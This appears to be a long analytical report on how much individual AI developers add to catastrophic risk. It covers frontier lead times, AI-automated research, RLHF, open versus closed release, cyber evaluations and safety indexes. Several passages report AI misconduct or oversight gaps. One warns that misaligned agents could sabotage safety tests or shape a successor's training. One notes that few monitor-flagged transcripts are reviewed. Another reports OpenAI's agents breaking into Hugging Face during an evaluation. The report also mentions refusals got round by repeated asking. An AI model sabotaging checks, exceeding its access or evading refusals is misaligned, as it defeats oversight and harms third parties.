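The estimate of seven weeks assumes that rivals would have worked just as fast without the leader. Rivals that were racing to catch it might have spent less and taken longer without it, and any that were copying its methods would have had to work them out themselves. Both effects would make the true delay longer than seven weeks. But many of the leader's researchers, investors and chips would probably have gone to its rivals, which would shorten the delay. Epoch's scores can't separate these effects, because they record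 only what happened with every company present.

Several leaders can also matter jointly when none of them matters much alone. Suppose that in mid-June 2026 we remove companies from Epoch's table and leave the other scores unchanged:

- Without Anthropic, the top score stays at 161.29.
- Without OpenAI, it falls to 161.00, which is worth about a week.
- Without both, it falls to 155.07, the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a loss of 6.2 points, or about five months of progress.

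This is close to the duplicate case, in which either of two companies is enough to create the risk. Removing Anthropic alone would not set the frontier back, and removing OpenAI alone would set it back only slightly, but removing both would set it back five months. The Shapley rule divides the 6.2 points almost evenly, with about 3.3 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Anthropic.

The effect is larger for a whole country. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Removing every American developer would delay the frontier by about seven months on the simple assumption, and by more if Chinese companies have relied on American methods. An American developer can reasonably say that its own departure would delay the frontier by only a few weeks, but that argument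 doesn't work against a rule that binds all American developers.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress has not sped up much, but that the acceleration becomes clear once METR adds the internal ones. A company could therefore be several months ahead without any leaderboard showing it.

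### AI systems that do the research

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so capability research can speed up further capability research. The companies publish figures on this themselves, using their own definitions:

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads": Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises |
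| Anthropic | Over 90% in August 2026 | Share in which Claude at least "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction |
| Anthropic | Over 90% in November 2026 | Share of the code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in November 2026 | Workdays of AI agent effort that its research organisation uses for each workday of human labour |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They use Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The other two figures come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

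These numbers are not enough to rank Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could run many agents that achieve little, or a few that make important discoveries, and the share of code written by AI does not distinguish trivial code from code for a new training method. Pistillo and colleagues write that the relationship between such measures and research progress is uncertain. They also complain that companies disclose the information voluntarily, sporadically and using different metrics.

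Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model put their productivity in October 2026 at around 12 times its normal level. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

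METR's own estimate is more useful because it measures results. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain. It also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain. The estimate covers only Anthropic, so it does not show how much OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up.

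The seven-week estimate depends heavily on that gap. If every developer doubles its speed, a two-point lead shrinks to three or four weeks. But suppose two companies start level and only one doubles its speed, from 14.5 to 29 points a year. After six months it is 7.25 points ahead, and its rival needs another six months to reach the same level. The faster company would then have a much weaker defence in saying "Somebody else would have done it soon".

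Automated research can also add risk directly. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successor, which might then inherit the problem. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review only about 50. These figures do not show that anything dangerous gets through, but a company that automates research faster than it can check the work takes on risk even if its rivals learn nothing from the research.

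### Safety research that improves products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the subject of the best-documented dispute about research that affects both safety and capability. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use.

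Christiano defended the work in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. He argued that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can study where those solutions fail, and that more ambitious proposals need the same technical ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, but they still have to learn from the judge's decisions.

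He thought research on RLHF had sped up AI progress only slightly, because other techniques worked nearly as well at the time and other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate what AI could do for longer, then invest and catch up abruptly. And he expected most useful safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, which is also part of the case for safety-minded developers joining the frontier.

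In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called these wild guesses.

Critics of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that it ignored ChatGPT. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and doubted that others would soon have done the same, since no independent laboratory had set up its own version between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

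Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more than RLHF. He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with ordinary users and made it much easier to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a product made without RLHF that was too erratic to sell. But his account of how Microsoft trained it rested on another commenter's guess, so the example is weak evidence.

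The two agreed more about the size of the effect than about its cause. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would do perhaps three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

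Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner and in a different way. If the safety work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward both the commercial gains and the chance to study the method's failures. Someone who discounts the harm because rivals would have caused it anyway has to discount the benefit in the same way. The disagreement then depends on whether a year's head start helped safety researchers more than it helped companies, and neither side had data on that.

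### What safety research can offset

A safety technique can most easily offset the risk from faster progress if other companies use it too. Suppose five companies each have models that would carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe without safeguards, and their safeguards remove 80% of that risk. Each company's remaining risk is 0.2%, so the total across all five is about 1%. One company then invents a technique that raises the share removed to 85%. The total falls by about 0.05 percentage points if only the inventor uses it, and by about 0.25 points if all five do.

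Now suppose the inventor also causes dangerous models to arrive seven weeks earlier, and that an extra year of preparation would have cut the industry's yearly risk by 0.4 points. Losing seven weeks of preparation would then add about 0.05 points. The technique would remove roughly that much risk if only the inventor used it, and about five times as much if every developer did. The figures are invented, but they show why adoption can matter more than the number of discoveries.

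Counting papers captures none of this. A paper that every company applies counts the same as one that nobody reads, and some safety papers mostly make products better. Capability research is also hard to count because a company can keep its most important advances secret. The work labelled "safety" has also changed over time. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted published safety papers by topic and found that work on understanding how models function fell from 55.9% of the total in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on robustness, defences, capability control and threats together rose from 18% to 60%, while theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

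A company that publishes a lot of research on blocking harmful requests may reduce misuse while doing little about loss of control. Even research on loss of control may help people find a problem without helping them fix it. Some reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made this point ("detection is not prevention") about research into models' inner workings and written reasoning.

Those topic counts describe the field as a whole, but the institute's July 2026 index compares companies. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in its "Existential Safety" category. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The grade also covers a company's overall strategy, its monitoring of its own systems and its support for outside researchers, so it doesn't show which company does the most useful research. It doesn't account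 for any risk that the company's capability research adds, either.

Another possible measure is the share of computing power a developer gives to safety research. Raj reports that in one sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its research computing power, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect guide, because safety research can take a lot of staff time without needing large training runs. The figures also depend on what Anthropic classifies as safety. An outside check was planned, but Pistillo and colleagues report that it was dropped from METR's review midway through.

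## How does releasing and using models change the contribution?

A company's research affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. How it releases and uses its models determines who gets those capabilities and what the company can still do if something goes wrong. The number of users matters more for some types of harm than for others.

### Why each route to harm puts different companies first

Harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed, so the companies with the largest consumer services rank first for this kind of harm. Meta claimed one billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. These counts are more than a year old, and weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable.

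User numbers are a poor proxy for catastrophic risk. Most accidents with chatbots harm people one at a time. A catastrophe would need a fault that does damage in many places at once, such as a fault in AI agents that help run power grids. A count of chatbot users doesn't show how many agents have that kind of access. It also leaves out people who run downloaded models on their own hardware, and all internal use by the company.

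One user may be enough to cause a catastrophe through misuse. Except for those who try only a famous chatbot, attackers can switch to whichever model helps them most, so the risk depends on the most capable weakly safeguarded model they can get.

Suppose 100 groups want to attack a power grid. Each would have a 10% chance of succeeding with full help from a closed model, but the model's safeguards stop 95 of them from getting that help, so it leads to an average of 0.5 successful attacks. A weaker open-weight model gives each group only a 2% chance of succeeding, but all 100 can use it with the safeguards removed, so it leads to an average of two successful attacks. The closed model would be more dangerous than the open-weight one if more than 20 groups got past its safeguards.

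A developer can lose control of an AI system that has no public users. During one of OpenAI's own evaluations, for example, its agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies that run the most capable systems and give them the most freedom are the most exposed to this risk, whether or not they have released those systems.

| Route to harm | What increases the risk | Companies likely to come first |
|---|---|---|
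| Accidents | More users and more conversations | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Misuse | More capable models that attackers can use with weak safeguards | Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi |
| Loss of control | More capable systems with wider permissions, including unreleased ones | Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google DeepMind |

These rankings are rough. The misuse ranking is based mostly on tests of hacking ability and could differ for biological weapons. It also includes Moonshot AI, which is not on the Future of Life Institute's list of nine companies.

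### What a developer can still do after release

Developers make models available in four main ways, and each leaves them with different options if they discover a problem.

| Way of release | Monitoring | Correction | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access for vetted users | The developer can log requests and knows which customer sent them | It can update the model and its filters for everyone | It can cut off one customer or all of them |
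| Public service with safeguards | It can log requests but often can't tell who is behind an account | It can update the model and its filters for everyone | It can ban accounts or close the service, though banned users may return under new names |
| Open weights | It sees only what people do on its own hosted version | It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch | It can delete its download page, but not the copies people already have |
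| Internal use only | It can log everything its staff and agents do | It can retrain the model or reduce its permissions | It can shut the model down, unless a copy has left the company |

On a public service, much of the protection may come from software around the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents biology tasks and recorded whether the provider's safety filter blocked the request or the model itself declined. The filter accounted for more refusals than the model did in most combinations of model and agent software. Such a filter runs on the provider's servers and would offer no protection if a thief copied the weights, so the security of a closed model's weights is part of its safeguards.

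A closed model is also the easiest kind to withdraw. The US government could order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. An order could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the misuse risk from openly releasing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

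In theory, a developer has the most control over a model that it uses only internally, but it has to notice a problem before it can act on it. Anthropic's staff review only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its monitors flag. Outsiders can't help much, because they may not know that the model exists.

### Restricted access for vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large US firms, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them. Such programmes are meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar capabilities become widely available.

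Some evidence suggests that this helped. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post summarising a paper that compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. Each of the 13 disclosed about 36 extra flaws a month on a base of 29, a gain of about 120%. The gain fell to about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate, because those 26 firms are more like the ones Anthropic chose. Both figures are based on disclosed flaws, which are only an indirect sign of how many attacks the programme prevented.

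OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with both public and restricted access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but vetted users can get looser restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research that only selected Daybreak customers can use. An estimate of Astra's contribution has to treat its two versions separately, because the public one reaches far more people, while the version for vetted users could do more damage if one of them misused it or lost control of an account.

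The protection also weakens as models with fewer restrictions catch up. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well several could break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one organisation's network into another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and DeepSeek's completed 21. Each attempt cost about $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with DeepSeek's. The simulated networks were much easier targets than a real company with a security team, so these percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

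### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first reached the level of a given open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with its general capability index, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the delay in days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the lag in hacking, alongside a general comparison, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber capabilities.

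| Estimate | Open-weight models | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Leading models | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Leading models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
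| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60 on the edition of the index that Epoch AI used. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Closed models then improved quickly, and three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly eight points ahead. Gaining eight points would take more than six months at the frontier's average pace since 2024.

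AISI measured the cyber lag in two ways. It first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, ranging in difficulty from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then had the models attack simulated networks on their own. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also expects its tests to slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

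AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026, though it may not have narrowed for the most capable models. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by the British and American institutes in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The test used 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

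A single benchmark can understate the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind.

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare. If closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model gains it in June, software makers have five months to find and repair the flaws it would expose. The delay helps only if software makers have access to the closed model and users install the repairs in time.

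### What GLM-5.2 would refuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 against leading closed models in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

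CAISI's results were more mixed. It sent GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. The model refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The two evaluations used different tasks, so both could be right. Wording probably explains much of the difference on cyber tasks, and an attacker can easily leave out the malicious purpose.

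Refusals protect less when people can download the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact and notes that users can remove them, so the results show the least help an attacker could get. Removing refusals takes little expertise or money. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safety training deliberately removed. Some attackers won't need a modified version. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a cyber task, AISI got around the refusal by asking a few more times.

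Size is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Few people own computers that can run it at a useful speed, but others can rent suitable machines or pay a company that hosts the model. A host can monitor its customers and apply its own filters, but an attacker can look for a host that doesn't.

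An equally capable closed model with GLM-5.2's refusal record would be less dangerous, because its developer could quickly add a filter. A refusal score on its own therefore understates the difference between Z.ai and a company that releases only closed models. It also provides little information about the risk of losing control of a model.

### The case for open weights

A fair estimate of contribution has to subtract the benefits of open weights. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own needs and rely on them without worrying that a provider will change or retire them. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Such savings make it cheaper to look for flaws in software,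 although they do not themselves reduce catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones, as Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews. A small hospital or charity would also lack access to such closed models, since vetted access tends to go to large firms and security specialists.

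Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without needing access from Z.ai. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions without some of their usual safeguards, which the public cannot get. Some safety research also needs the weights, for example to study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

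Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that anyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, which also allows people to fix them. That argument works better for ordinary open-source software than for AI models. A programmer can read a program's code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way, and most open-weight developers keep their training data secret. Even when someone finds a fix, people who want the unsafe version can keep it.

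People who worry about structural harm may care most about the concentration of power. Under Project Glasswing, one company decided who could use an unusually powerful tool. Its list included only one bank, and Chinese firms could not join. Open weights reduce this concentration by giving everyone else an alternative that nobody can switch off, but they do not remove it, because few organisations can afford to train such models or run them at scale. There are many benchmarks for hacking but no test that measures this benefit, so a comparison based on test results will tend to make open-weight developers look worse.

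Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". This is true when comparing open and closed release of the same model, because open release takes away options the developer would otherwise have. A closed developer may still contribute more to catastrophic risk than an open-weight one if its models are much more capable or far more of its agents are running. Princen also has a commercial reason to stress the risks of open-weight models, since Anthropic competes with them.

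Evidence of actual harm is hard to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when cyber risks from AI began to materialise, but his best guess is that the disclosures also reflect more people and money going into repairs. A rise in reported flaws could come from attackers, defenders with restricted models, or anyone with an open-weight model. Without knowing which models people used, we can't tell how much of the harm or the repair work open weights caused.

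### Staged release and the second open model

A developer can also combine restricted and open release. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, then gave selected security partners access and delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

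The delay gave Z.ai's partners some of the benefits that Mythos Preview gave the Glasswing firms. The difference was that Z.ai planned from the start to give up control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a developer open a model further only after a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that greater openness is safe. This would fit the evidence better than a fixed waiting period, because the time defenders need depends on what the model can do. But it would be costly for a company whose customers chose it for its open weights.

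How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on which open models already exist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and rates its effect on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control as "Limited". A baseline that includes existing AI models assigns most of the added risk to the first open model to pass a dangerous level of capability, so each later model can appear to add little.

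Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference Moonshot, the current leader in open-weight models, makes. On 3 December 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. If no other open model came between them, removing Moonshot would have left the best open-weight model 84 days further behind. That matches the longest of the three delays calculated earlier for OpenAI at the closed frontier. The effect might have been smaller if Z.ai or DeepSeek had hurried to fill the gap, and larger if they had been learning from Moonshot's published models.

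## What do published ratings of safety practice measure?

A company's safety practice determines the share s in the earlier calculation, and therefore how much of its models' danger remains after safeguards. Nobody outside the companies can measure s directly, so several organisations instead rate what companies publish, what they promise, and what outsiders can observe of their conduct. People who rank developers by safety usually cite one of these ratings.

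### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of a report the institute publishes about twice a year. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws |
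| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, response to serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very capable systems, monitoring of internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy, treatment of past whistleblowers |
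| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to models, incident reporting, positions on AI laws |

The institute's staff collected the evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and the press. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins by companies' AI agents that became known in July, including the attack on Hugging Face.

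Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and did not score the indicators separately. Each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. It then averaged the six domain scores, so Information Sharing counts as much as Existential Safety.

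| Company | Overall score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Overall score, December 2025 | Existential Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | F |
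| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | F |

The report's text contradicts its tables in two places. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ overall, and another gives C- as the highest grade for Existential Safety, though no company got more than a D+ in the tables.

Existential Safety is the domain most directly about catastrophic risk, and it has the lowest grades. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for the systems they are trying to build. The three got higher grades than the other companies because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

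Reviewers also found gaps in Risk Assessment, where the leading companies did better. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. Such a trial compares people who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. Almost no company had a fully independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

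### How precise the grades are

Small differences in these scores mean very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. By July, its score had dropped by 0.03 points and its grade had fallen to a C. The institute appears to round letter grades down, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+.

A single reviewer could cause a change of that size. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one gives a company a B instead of a C. The domain score rises by a quarter of a point, and the overall score by about 0.04. That is more than OpenAI lost and about four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much less sensitive to one reviewer's grade. To close it, Meta would have to gain about 0.7 points, or two thirds of a letter grade, in every domain.

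Averages can also hide disagreement. An A, a C and an F average to a C, and so do three Cs. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed that a company was mediocre or split over whether it was good or terrible.

Changes in method also make editions difficult to compare, and may account for some of the movement in the table. Between December and July, the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain, and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined the panel. Small differences in score could also change a company's rank. In December, only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh, so Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh look larger than they would have if scores had been further apart. xAI's score did fall sharply, by 0.52 points, and DeepSeek's fell by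 0.55.

The panel did not always apply an indicator to every company. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all dropped earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral seek defence partnerships. But in their comments, reviewers explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic. They may have had good reasons, since Anthropic moved into national security work early, but similar conduct may have lowered the other companies' ratings less.

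The institute acknowledges several of these limits. It writes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, because it can't verify them.

Some important precautions hardly appear in the index. The institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. This protection is one of the most important safeguards for closed models, which make up most of what the top-ranked companies release. The institute also expects its method to undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

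### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, rates only the text of companies' safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines twelve frameworks from companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. It excludes model documentation, research papers and any practice a company hasn't written into its framework. This keeps the comparison fair to smaller companies, which publish less.

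The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company sets a maximum level of risk it will accept, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework that never mentions such a limit scores 0%, one that partly covers it scores 25%, and one that meets the highest possible standard scores 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

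One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, and another did it for the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores (12 frameworks times 65 criteria), so readers can dispute a particular judgement, which they can't do with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

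Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important. The four groups then count equally towards the total. These are the results for the five companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index, along with G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that scored lowest:

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
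|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

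For the last row, SaferAI combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. For instance, Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25% and the other eight scored nothing, so the last row uses 75%. Its total is 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of the commitments behind that total, which is evidence that better commitments are practical, though not proof that a single company could make them all.

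The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established arrangements from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Scores for analysing risk are low even in the last row, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. All twelve scored 10% or less on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, and their plans for loss of control consisted mostly of open research questions.

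SaferAI gave Anthropic a score of 34% against a deliberately demanding standard, drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The score does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires, and SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's scores measure whether a company has made a commitment in writing, and the company may do more or less than it promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. xAI had also published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds.

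The scores also don't measure the quality of the promised process. A company could score highly for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time. It could also score highly for promising an outside audit but hire an auditor with little expertise. SaferAI's researchers give both examples and say that only internal documents and evidence on how well safeguards perform could show how good a process is.

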